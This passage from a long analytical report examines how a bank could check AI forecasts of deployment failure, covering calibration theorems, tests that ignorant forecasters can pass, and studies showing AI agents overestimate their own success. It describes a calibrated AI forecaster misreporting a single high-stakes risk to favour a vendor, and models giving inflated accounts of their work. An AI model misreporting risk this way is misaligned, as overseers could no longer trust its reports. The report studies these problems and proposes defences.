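No bank will run thousands of deployments to check one forecast. An AI forecaster can produce thousands of forecasts about other unlikely events with fairly little effort, but the records of what happened then need to be extremely reliable. Bosse and colleagues found one false alarm per 100 questions. At that rate, 3,000 events with no real failures would appear to include about 30 failures.

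### Relying on the record for a new event

An overseer studies a forecaster's past events in order to decide about the next one. The argument by Höltgen that a good record is unlikely to be luck rests on a formula. Take a population of forecasts and define the average error as the difference between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. Among all possible samples of d forecasts, the share whose average error looks better than the population's by ε or more is less than

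exp(−dε²/2)

In Höltgen's example, an error of 20 percentage points appears to be less than 5 points, so ε is 0.15. The formula gives exp(−2.25), or about 10.5 per cent, for samples of 200, slightly more than the 10 per cent Höltgen states. For samples of 500, it gives about 0.4 per cent.

An error of 20 points would be enormous for a forecast of 3 per cent. To be fairly sure that the real error is below 3 points when the measured error is 1 point, we need an ε of 0.02, for which the same formula requires about 15,000 forecasts. The bound is cautious because it covers every kind of population, and a test designed for small probabilities would need fewer. Still, the bank can't learn much about risks of 3 per cent from a few hundred good forecasts about elections and football matches.

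The bigger difficulty, as with new AI models, is that the next event may not come from the population that produced the record.

Sometimes a forecaster's new questions differ from the past ones only in the mix of events. Suppose 900 past questions were about software outages, with an error of 1 point, and 100 were about payments, with an error of 8 points in the same direction. The overall error is 1.7 points, but a client who asks only about payments should expect an error closer to 8. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends correcting for this in tests of AI systems by weighting each class of case by how often it will occur in practice. Weighting cannot correct for a class that has no past cases.

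For a completely new kind of event, the overseer could check how well calibrated the forecaster was when it first moved to other new subjects. Suppose the record has 2,000 forecasts on eight subjects, and the forecaster was calibrated from the start on seven of them but off by 20 percentage points on the eighth. The record is then closer to a sample of eight than a sample of 2,000 for predicting performance on a ninth subject. One bad result in eight is a reason to be cautious about the new forecasts, but not to ignore the record.

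*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a test that aims to certify that an AI system has only a small chance of failing in a new way. A developer runs the system repeatedly on independent inputs and records whether each failure is of a kind already seen. The result would be useful evidence for the bank if the test inputs resembled its own suppliers and invoices. Otherwise, the bank could still encounter failures that the tests could not have produced.

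Dawid thinks a forecaster whose earlier probabilities have passed enough tests deserves "some limited confidence" about a new case, such as that of Cain, a prisoner who may get parole. Dawid adds that forecasters may do better if they use only a few simple facts about each case, because their forecasts will be less specific but easier to make reliable.

Vovk is more willing to trust written theories than people, whose forecasts can deteriorate suddenly for many reasons. Rules in books, such as the genetics of colour blindness, can come close to giving objective probabilities if they have survived serious tests and we know clearly when they apply. An AI model with a fixed prompt and settings is in some ways more like a book than a person, since it does not get tired and its rules stay the same. But nobody can yet state clearly which questions it forecasts well, so it meets only part of Vovk's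 condition.

### Forecasts that overlap or share a cause

So far, each new event has added new evidence, but overlapping forecasts can count the same event many times. Suppose the forecaster gives the bank a new 3 per cent forecast every morning for a year, each covering the next 90 days. A single bad payment on day 100 falls within 90 of these forecasts. If the sceptic multiplied the capital by five for each of them, that one payment would increase it by a factor of 5^90, even though the year contains only about four separate 90-day periods.

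Vovk (2025), in *A law of large numbers for predicting several steps ahead*, works out how much overlap costs. If a forecaster makes N forecasts, each K steps ahead, the total gap between forecasts and outcomes will with probability at least 1 − ε be less than

√(8K(N + K) ln(2/ε))

This is informative only when K is much smaller than N. For a year of daily 90-day forecasts, with ε at 5 per cent, the formula allows a gap of about 1,100, which no record of 365 forecasts could exceed. Vovk shows that we cannot do much better in general, because one coin toss might decide K outcomes in a row. N outcomes then contain no more evidence than N/K tosses.

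One remedy is to split the forecasts into non-overlapping series, for example by taking every 90th forecast, and to bet on each series with its own stake. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) does this with forecasts of inflation several periods ahead and combines the results. With this method, the 1/C limit no longer covers the highest point that the combined capital ever reaches. It still holds for the average of the separate capitals on a date chosen in advance, because an average of e-values is always an e-value, as Henzi and Ziegel explain.

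A shared cause has the same effect even when the forecasts cover different companies. Suppose 100 banks start using one developer's agent on the same day, and there is a 3 per cent chance that the model has a flaw that makes every one of them send a bad payment. A forecast of 3 per cent for each bank is then correct, but the number of failures will be either 0 or 100, even though the expected number is 3. If all 100 fail, a sceptic who multiplies the returns on the bets will treat one piece of bad luck as overwhelming evidence against the forecasts. A sceptic who instead splits the stake equally among the banks, betting as if the rate were 15 per cent, will get back five dollars for each dollar staked, which is the correct return for a single event.

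Multiplying would be fair if the forecaster saw each bank's outcome before giving the forecast for the next. After the first bank failed, a competent forecaster would raise the probability for the second, and one who kept saying 3 per cent would deserve to lose.

Shared causes can also make a good record look better than it is. If 3,000 deployments without a failure all ran on the same four models, they may be no better evidence about flaws in the models themselves than four deployments. The committee should therefore check how many models the record includes, as well as how many deployments, before relying on the 3/n rule.

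## Can a forecaster pass the test without deserving trust?

A long record of good calibration doesn't prove to the committee that a forecaster knows anything about payment agents. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can become calibrated whatever happens. The bank may have more reason to worry about a knowledgeable forecaster, which can stay calibrated while misleading the people who rely on it.

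### Why a fixed rule can fail

The weakest test only compares the average forecast with the share of events that happen. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple rule for passing it without knowing anything about the events. The forecaster keeps a running total of the forecasts so far, counting 100 per cent as 1, minus the number of events that happened. The first forecast is 50 per cent, and each later one is 100 per cent if the total is below zero and 0 per cent if it is above. The total never gets further than 0.5 from zero, so after 1,000 forecasts the average forecast is within 0.05 percentage points of the actual frequency.

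These forecasts are useless, and they fail when we group events by the probability they were given and check each group separately. On that stricter test, every fixed rule fails in Dawid's imagined climate, where it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, uses a milder climate, where it rains 60 per cent of the time after a forecast of 10 per cent and 20 per cent of the time after a forecast of 80 per cent. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, shows that such failures are not unusual. However a weather record begins, it can continue in a way that ruins a given forecaster's calibration.

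The argument works because anyone who knows the forecaster's rule can predict today's forecast, so the weather can depend on it. A forecaster who chooses partly at random prevents this, because knowing the rule is no longer enough to predict the forecast.

### How an ignorant forecaster becomes calibrated

Foster and Vohra let the forecaster randomise. Its opponent may know the forecaster's method and every past forecast, but must choose today's weather before seeing today's forecast. Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) gives a short proof that the forecaster can then always pass the test.

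1. Treat forecasting as a game that lasts a fixed number of days. A "rainmaker" chooses each day whether it rains, and the forecaster picks a number from a short list: 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 per cent. The forecaster's penalty is the average gap between each number and the share of rainy days among the days that received it, weighted by how often the forecaster used it.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's plan, which might involve rolling dice. It could then work out the chance of rain each day and announce the nearest number on the list. Rounding costs at most 5 percentage points, and over enough days bad luck adds at most about 5 more. So for every plan there is a reply that keeps the expected error within 10 points.
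3. Now apply the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. If a game has finitely many options and the players may randomise, and if every plan of one player has a good reply, then the other player has a single randomised plan that is good against all of them. The forecaster can follow that plan without knowing anything about the rainmaker.

The third step looks like a fallacy. As Hart points out, the fact that every child has a mother does not mean that one person is the mother of all children. Several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that its result could not be true.

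Hart also shows that a thousand days are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 10 points, and a million days are enough for 1 point.

The forecaster in this proof uses the outcomes of earlier days but needs no understanding of rain. In *Calibration*, a survey of the later work, Foster and Vohra (2011) explain that calibration guarantees only that past forecasts will eventually look consistent with past outcomes. It does not guarantee that the next forecasts will be close to the right probabilities, which is what the committee wants to know.

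### Sandroni's theorem

We might hope to find a better test. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni showed that a very large class of tests has the same weakness. His theorem has two conditions:

- The test gives its verdict after a finite number of outcomes.
- It passes a true expert with high probability, say 95 per cent. A true expert is someone who reports the actual probabilities, and this condition must hold whatever process produces the events.

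For any such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about the process has a randomised strategy that passes with at least the same probability, whatever happens. The proof uses the same kind of game. If the opponent announced the process that would produce the events, the forecaster could report it and would pass with that probability by the second condition. A version of the minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can do as well without the announcement by randomising.

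Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that rarely rejects sound forecasts and uses only the forecasts and outcomes so far. The betting test meets both conditions, so an ignorant forecaster can pass it too. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this because, as Foster and Vohra point out, a random choice among tests that meet both conditions also meets them.

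*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives an example of how easily an ignorant forecaster can pass a test. Suppose forecasters pass if they gave the actual sequence of wet and dry days over ten days a higher probability than some benchmark did. There are 1,024 possible sequences. An ignorant forecaster picks one at random, declares it impossible, and slightly raises the benchmark's probability for each of the others. It fails only if the sequence it picked occurs, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. Requiring forecasters to beat the benchmark by a wide margin would prevent this, but an expert who agreed with the benchmark would also fail.

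### Ways around the theorem

Each way out gives up one of the assumptions.

A forecaster normally reveals only its predictions given what has actually happened. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that an overseer can do better by demanding the forecaster's whole theory before the first outcome, meaning a probability for every possible continuation. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct an explicit test of this kind in *A Nonmanipulable Test*. Whatever random method an ignorant forecaster uses to choose its theory, there are sequences of outcomes on which it is certain to fail. The test needs an infinite record, though, and even versions that can reject a forecaster after finitely many outcomes can take extremely long to do so.

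The idea may still be more practical for AI systems than for people. An economist can hardly write down a forecast for every possible future, but an overseer who keeps a copy of an AI model, with its prompt and settings, can test what it would have forecast if the first three deployments had failed.

Some assumptions about the world make it possible to test a forecaster. If the overseer knows that every deployment fails with the same unknown probability, a forecaster has to name that probability, and a charlatan's guess will probably be wrong. Pomatto works out which assumptions make testing possible, and shows that the best test then compares the forecaster with an imaginary observer who starts with vague beliefs and learns from the data. But as Olszewski and Sandroni note, an overseer who knows that the probability is the same for every deployment could estimate it from the data without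 hiring a forecaster.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) describes a test that checks each combination of forecasts separately. For example, it groups together all the months in which one forecaster gave a 40 per cent chance of rising unemployment and another gave 30. Unemployment cannot rise in both 40 and 30 per cent of those months, so if such months keep coming, at least one forecaster will fail. A true expert always passes in the long run. A false expert tested alongside a true one fails under all but a small set of possible processes, though "small" is meant in a technical sense and does not mean improbable.

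Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed comparing two forecasters by their likelihood ratio over a whole record. If one is informed, the test will probably identify that forecaster within a fixed number of events, unless the two gave nearly the same forecasts. If neither is informed, the test still produces a winner. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives an example in which whether it rains depends on a fair coin toss, and one forecaster always says 60 per cent while the other always says 10. A good comparison should favour the first, although both are wrong.

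Feinberg and Stewart also have to assume that false experts cannot coordinate their random choices, because otherwise they could act as one forecaster and pass together. Two copies of one AI model could easily coordinate if they shared a source of random numbers. The bank should therefore get its rival forecast from a different developer.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) proposes a contract that only experts accept. The paper defines an expert as someone who can find out more, rather than someone who already knows the probabilities. Under the contract, the forecaster receives a fee, names the least likely outcome, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs.

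Suppose there are two possible outcomes and two theories, each of which gives a different outcome a 75 per cent chance. The fee is 45,000 dollars and the penalty 100,000. A charlatan who has no idea which theory is right expects to pay the penalty half the time, and so to lose 5,000 dollars on average. An expert who starts out equally unsure can run a pilot study that points to the right theory three times in four. The study lowers the chance of the penalty to 37.5 per cent, so the expert gains 7,500 dollars on average, minus the cost of the study. If the study costs less than that, the expert will accept the offer even though the charlatan would decline it.

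A charlatan who is convinced of one theory will still accept, because he thinks he has only a 25 per cent chance of a penalty. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to every expert is also acceptable to charlatans with certain opinions, and that if experts cannot learn anything new, no contract can separate experts from charlatans.

The simple contract would also fail at the bank. Whether the risk is 3 or 30 per cent, a bad payment is less likely than not, so a pilot study would never change the forecaster's answer. The bank would have to penalise the forecaster about five times as heavily for missing a bad payment as for raising a false alarm.

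### Calibrated and misleading

The dishonest forecaster discussed so far was ignorant, but the one in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) knows the true probabilities and has a stake in what its audience does. The audience follows the forecasts as long as they stay calibrated. Over a long record, the forecaster can group cases with different true probabilities and report the average probability for each group. This lets it be vaguer than its honest forecasts would be, but not more confident. If its honest forecasts are 20 and 80 per cent, it can report 40 and 60 and stay calibrated, but it can't do so with 0 and 100.

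A forecaster can profit from being vague. Suppose a vendor earns a commission on every deployment that goes ahead without extra checks. The checks cost 10,000 dollars, as in the bank's more expensive case, so the vendor's clients order them when the forecast is above 10 per cent. The vendor has 100 clients and knows which are risky.

| Deployments | Actual risk | Honest forecast | Forecast that suits the vendor |
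|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| 21 | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 19 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The forecasts in the last column are perfectly calibrated. Among the 81 deployments at 10 per cent, we should expect 1.8 failures from the safe ones and 6.3 from the risky ones, which makes 8.1. The vendor now earns 81 commissions instead of 60.

With honest forecasts, checks and failures would cost the clients an average of 580,000 dollars in total. With the vendor's forecasts, they cost 1 million, the same as ignoring the vendor and checking everything. Jain and Perchet prove that people who act on calibrated forecasts do at least as well in the long run as they would with the best single policy for all cases. In this example the clients do only as well, so they gain nothing from the vendor's knowledge.

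Individual clients can fare worse than the averages suggest. In one of Jain and Perchet's examples, a financial platform knows each day that the chance of a good market is either 5 or 95 per cent, but reports 15 or 85 because vaguer forecasts keep users on the site longer. To stay calibrated, it has to report 85 per cent on one in nine of the days when it knows the chance is 5 per cent.

### One false report among a thousand

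A vendor that wants to mislead only one client can keep its other forecasts honest. Suppose it has made 999 honest forecasts and believes the bank's risk is 30 per cent, but reports 3 per cent. Its average forecast over the 1,000 events falls by 0.00027 (0.27 / 1,000). A single false report can change the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency by at most 0.001. If we calculate the error separately for each forecast value, as Hart does, the limit is 0.002, because the event leaves one group and joins another. Ordinary chance variation changes both measures by much more than these limits.

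Even a perfect record cannot rule out a false report on the deployment that matters. The record supports the 3 per cent forecast only if the forecaster could not tell that this deployment was special, or had no reason to treat it differently. A vendor that stands to win a large contract from the bank meets neither condition.

### How much this matters for AI systems

The theorems about ignorant forecasters concern the worst case. They show that a calibrated record cannot prove knowledge, but a calibrated AI system may still have it. The calibration they guarantee is also too coarse for rare risks. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) describes a practical algorithm for the ignorant forecaster, but also cites a proof that no strategy can guarantee a total error that grows more slowly than about T^0.544, where T is the number of forecasts. Ignoring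 constant factors, that is an average error of about 4 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts, which is larger than a 3 per cent risk itself.

Real events, however, are not chosen to make a forecaster fail, so a forecaster can often become calibrated much sooner and by cruder means. If about 3 in 100 deployments fail, a forecaster that says 3 per cent every time will be calibrated without reading any files. I think this is a more realistic danger than an AI system that uses Foster and Vohra's strategy. It is also easier to catch, because a proper scoring rule will give a better score to any forecaster that can tell the risky deployments from the safe ones.

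An informed forecaster needs only a motive to misreport and a way to recognise when misreporting would help, even if the world isn't hostile and the record is short. This could happen without the AI system intending anything, because its developer could train it on sales as well as accuracy, or the vendor could adjust its answers before passing them on.

The overseer can make such cases harder to recognise by choosing the test questions and mixing the real one in with them. Suppose the bank's question is one of 50 about similar payment agents, all with a risk of about 30 per cent, and nothing in the wording shows which one has a contract attached. A vendor that wants to report 3 per cent for the bank must report it for all 50. It would be predicting one or two failures when about 15 are likely, and would soon be caught. This protection fails if the size of the bank or the timing of the question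 reveals which case is real.

The committee should also have the forecaster commit to all 50 numbers before any of the outcomes are known. The ignorant strategies work by adjusting to earlier results, and here there would be none to adjust to. If the events are independent, an ignorant forecaster then cannot guarantee calibration, because all 50 agents might fail or none might. Commitment also prevents the vendor from revising its numbers once it learns which client is about to sign.

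High-stakes forecasts need to be graded separately. Among 1,000 forecasts about everything, 20 false ones about large contracts would be easy to miss. If those 20 each gave a 3 per cent chance of failure when the real risk was 30 per cent, we would expect 0.6 failures and see about six. The committee has to define the group by contract size before the outcomes are in. Even then, a vendor that lies only once will probably escape detection.

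The best protection against that one lie is a rival forecaster that has the same file and earns nothing from the bank's decision. If the rival's forecast is 30 per cent, the committee will know before the first payment that it should ask why the forecasts differ, even though it won't know which is right.

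## How accurate are AI systems' probabilities where outcomes have been counted?

A rival forecaster helps the committee only if its probabilities are reasonably accurate. Researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of AI forecasts against outcomes. The best AI systems predict elections, prices and other public events about as well as the best human forecasters do. But AI systems are usually far too optimistic about whether an AI agent's work will succeed, which is closer to the bank's question.

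### Public events

The best-known comparison of AI systems with people is ForecastBench, an ongoing test with 500 questions in each round. A program generates half of them from data such as share prices and conflict statistics. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The test compares AI systems with a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

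According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the answers of several language models. Its comparison with the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 41 per cent of the time. This gives no reason to think that they differ, but it does not show that they are equal. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

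The company Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters also hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although they normally do better in teams. The company also objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, mostly require looking up data, and that few resemble the unfamiliar problems its clients bring.

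The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### Copying the market

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench's prompts include the market's price, which is in effect a crowd's probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

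Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how much seeing the market price improves AI forecasts. ForecastBench rates forecasters on an index where always saying 50 per cent scores 50 points. Its own baseline models scored about 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher still, at 70.9. Nearly all of these models' apparent skill therefore came from the market price.

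The leading forecasters do seem to improve on the market prices they are shown. Cassi's system scored about 76.6, and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6. But of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The entries were at some disadvantage, because the test used market prices ten days newer than those in the prompts. Even so, three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than a forecaster who copied the older price.

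The bank has no market price to give its forecaster. A high score on market questions is therefore weak evidence about the 3 per cent, unless the vendor can show how its system performs without a price.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market data. In September 2025 the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100 per cent chance, while the market-implied chance was in the low 90s. The cut came, but it favours the superforecasters' forecast by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 to 1, which is very little evidence that they knew better.

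### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a tournament that avoids several of these problems. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI systems, or bots, answered the same 99 new questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots from 173 entrants by their scores on other questions, so no bot could make the team through luck on the 99 shared questions.

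For a yes-or-no event that happens, the bot team scores

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

so a negative score means that the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, roughly what they would score by giving 57 per cent to something that happens when the professionals give it 70. By spring 2026 their average was −1.25. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that it was −0.26 in the summer, like giving 70 per cent instead of 70.2. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5 per cent of the time.

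Individual professionals still have an advantage. Four of them beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Choosing the bots carefully also matters, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a system from the company Preseen came third in a recent season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest by late August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. A season has only about fifty questions, so the exact rankings depend a good deal on luck.

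All these results compare forecasters with one another or with a market. They do not show whether events an AI system gives a 3 per cent probability happen 3 per cent of the time.

### When the answer leaks

ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments use questions about events that have not happened yet. Waiting for the outcomes is slow, so many researchers use backtests, in which an AI system has to forecast past events as if it did not know the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways the answers can leak.

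The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose researchers in 2025 test a system on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, it must be no. In one published set, at least 3.8 per cent of the questions could be answered this way, because only one answer could have been known so early. In another, at least 10 per cent were trivial for a similar reason.

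Searches can leak answers even when researchers restrict them to old documents. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became widely known only with the pandemic. A model may also know about events after the official cutoff date of its training data. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, recommend live tests to protect against both kinds of leak.

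Live questions prevent all three kinds of leak, but not copying. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them, but bots can still look for prices elsewhere. The *Financial Times* test was a backtest with controls on the model's cutoff date, so the reliability of its result depends on how well those controls worked.

Paleka and colleagues also warn that the winner of a large contest may only have made a lucky bet. A system that treats one election result as certain will do very well on dozens of related questions if it is right. Metaculus's separate qualifying questions do not fully prevent this, because they cover the same months and the same bet could succeed in both sets. The two close results, in spring and summer, are better evidence than either alone.

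### Forecasting an agent's success

The bank wants to know whether an agent will do its job properly, and AI systems have a much worse record on questions like that. Kaddour and colleagues studied how three models assessed their own work on 100 software repairs. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate of the chance that a repair would work was 99 per cent before it started and 77 per cent after it finished, but only 22 per cent of the repairs worked.

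Seeing more of the work did not help the models much. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58 to 17 per cent over the course of the work, but it fell about as much for successful repairs as for failed ones. Seeing the finished repair seemed to make the models slightly worse at telling good repairs from bad ones, perhaps because a plausible repair is reassuring, though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

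These models are no longer the newest, but later ones have the same fault. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chances of completing computer tasks by typing commands. The researchers then ran every task 32 times from a fresh start, which nobody can do with the bank's 90 days. The largest model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on an easier set of tasks and by 15 on a harder one. The two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, gave itself an 88 per cent chance of success on a task that it failed all 32 times.

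In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 unsolved conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). After the researchers removed those that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled 9, all with computer-checked proofs. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent. A forecaster who knew the overall success rate in advance and always said 10 per cent would have scored about 0.09.

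Part of this error comes from how the model chose the problems. A forecaster that keeps only the cases with high estimates will keep many whose estimates are too high. The bank would have a similar problem if it approved only the deployments with the lowest forecast risk.

The table turns these forecasts of success into forecasts of failure, which are easier to compare with the bank's 3 per cent.

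| Model and task | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, software repairs | 27% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, software repairs | 23% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, software repairs | 39% | 73% |
| GLM-5.2, easier computer tasks | 14% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, easier computer tasks | 20% | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, conjectures | 38% | 90% |

The models failed roughly two to three and a half times as often as they predicted. If the bank's forecaster understated the risk by the same factor, the real risk would be about 6 to 10 per cent. But the models failed at least a quarter of the time on each of these tasks, and the error could be larger or smaller where failures are rare.

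The forecasts were still somewhat informative, because most models tended to give higher probabilities to tasks they completed than to tasks they failed. For a randomly chosen pair of conjectures, one that ChatGPT settled and one that it did not, there is about a 71 per cent chance that it gave the settled one a higher probability, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) also found that all the models in a wider range were overconfident but most ranked tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at ranking tasks, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve.

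A second AI system can make the same error as the first. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, three models predicted whether software repairs would work before the repairs began. They agreed in 87 per cent of cases, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct. If the bank's two forecasters had both given a probability of 3 per cent, their agreement should not have greatly reassured the committee, even if the forecasters came from different companies.

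### Why the two records differ

The difference is partly due to which systems researchers tested. The bots that nearly matched the professionals were the best ten of hundreds and had been built specifically for forecasting. Most of the estimates of agents' success came from a general model with a short prompt. The 274-bot team's poor score suggests that ordinary AI forecasters would do much worse than the best ten on public events too.

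Forecasters also have more information about public events. They can look up how often similar things have happened, read the news and see what other people expect. An agent about to repair a program has no published failure rate for that repair. ForecastBench's baseline models did little better than guessing 50 per cent every time when they weren't given the market price, which suggests that losing this kind of information can make forecasts much less accurate.

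Expecting little to change works well for public events. The answer to two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring tournament was no, and Metaculus instructs its in-house bots to give extra weight to the status quo. But sensible plans for difficult tasks often fail, even though it is natural to expect them to work. Khaitan and colleagues found that ChatGPT repeatedly mistook a promising first step for a complete proof.

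A model's favouritism towards its own work does not fully explain its overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own repairs 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs higher than its own, and the models were overconfident about both their own repairs and those of other models. Using a separate forecaster may therefore reduce the bias, but the bank cannot rely on this to remove it.

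None of these studies tested the same system on both kinds of question, so we cannot say how much each explanation contributes. A specialised forecasting system might do much better on the bank's question than the models in the table, but its tournament results do not show that it would.

### Correcting the overconfidence

If a forecaster is consistently too optimistic, an overseer with enough past outcomes can correct for it. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex with a standard formula that adjusts each forecast based on past outcomes. The average gap between its forecasts and the actual success rate, measured across groups of similar forecasts, fell from 42 percentage points to 1. Telling the model to look for bugs reduced the gap only to 30 points. But the formula does not help the model tell good repairs from bad ones, and a correction that works for software repairs may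 be wrong for payments.

Hathidara directly trained a small model's forecasts of its own success at simulated household chores. The model attempted each chore six times, and its reward depended partly on the Brier score of its stated chances of success. Training reduced the average gap from 42 percentage points to less than 12. From the first step of an attempt, the trained model could recognise which chores it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same chore.

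That limit matters to the bank because a forecaster with the same weakness might know that payment agents are riskier than other agents without knowing whether this one will go wrong. The committee could already learn that payment agents are riskier from a well-chosen reference class.

An easier remedy is to show a model its past failures. Barkan and colleagues found that this made some models less overconfident and improved their decisions about which tasks to attempt, while others hardly changed. All the models' decisions were fairly sensible given their own probability estimates, so the bad decisions came mainly from errors in those estimates.

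### Unfamiliar kinds of question

The bank's question is also conditional, because it asks what will happen if the agent runs with certain controls. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. AI systems may have improved since then, and the institute is preparing a new test. Experts Alexander consulted thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

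Forecasters also do poorly at predicting progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI then solved one. One such miss would not prove much, but Alexander notes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. These misses may share a single cause, but they are still a reason for caution about a deployment that uses a new model, because a forecaster may misjudge what the agent can do.

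The usual scores show very little about accuracy on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that are close to coin tosses and 50 about events that happen 5 per cent of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses on the coin tosses gets an average Brier score of 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but is moderately good at the coin tosses gets about 0.10, which is better. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 points of 0 or 100 per cent. But errors about small risks barely change the Brier score, so a system could always say 3 per cent when the right figure is 1 and still rank near the top.

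### Specific deployments

No published study appears to have collected AI systems' estimates of how likely particular AI deployments are to fail and compared them with what happened. The closest work is on changes to ordinary software, a small share of which cause serious faults.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes language models that were trained on past code changes at Meta to rank new ones by risk. If Meta held back the 10 per cent of changes ranked riskiest, its existing statistical model would catch 28 per cent of the changes that cause severe faults, and the best language model would catch about 42 per cent. Without training on past faults, the language models did worse than the statistical one. Meta (2025) says that risk scores like these allowed engineers to release more than 10,000 changes during one sensitive period in 2024 with little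 disruption, but does not say how many faults occurred.

Amazon's video service, where about 5 per cent of code changes lead to an incident, tried the simpler approach of asking a general AI model. Kurup, Suh and colleagues, in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, since superseded, on 2,980 past changes, of which 149 were risky. Given a few examples, the model caught about 116 of the risky changes but also raised more than 600 false alarms. A conventional program trained on features of the code caught about as many with roughly ten false alarms. That program may have had an unfair advantage, because its training data included changes made after some of those it was tested on.

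Both groups measured how many harmful changes their models caught. Neither checked whether 3 in 100 of the changes with a 3 per cent score went wrong. A bank could use models like these to decide which deployments to examine first. Before reading the scores as probabilities, it would have to compare them with its own count of failures.

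## What can be checked before the outcome is known?

The committee has to approve or refuse the deployment before the first payment, when there is no outcome to grade. It can still test the forecaster by asking it related questions, tracking how its probability changes, and giving it questions with known answers. It can also compare the forecaster with others and examine the reasons for its estimate of 3 per cent.

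### Related questions

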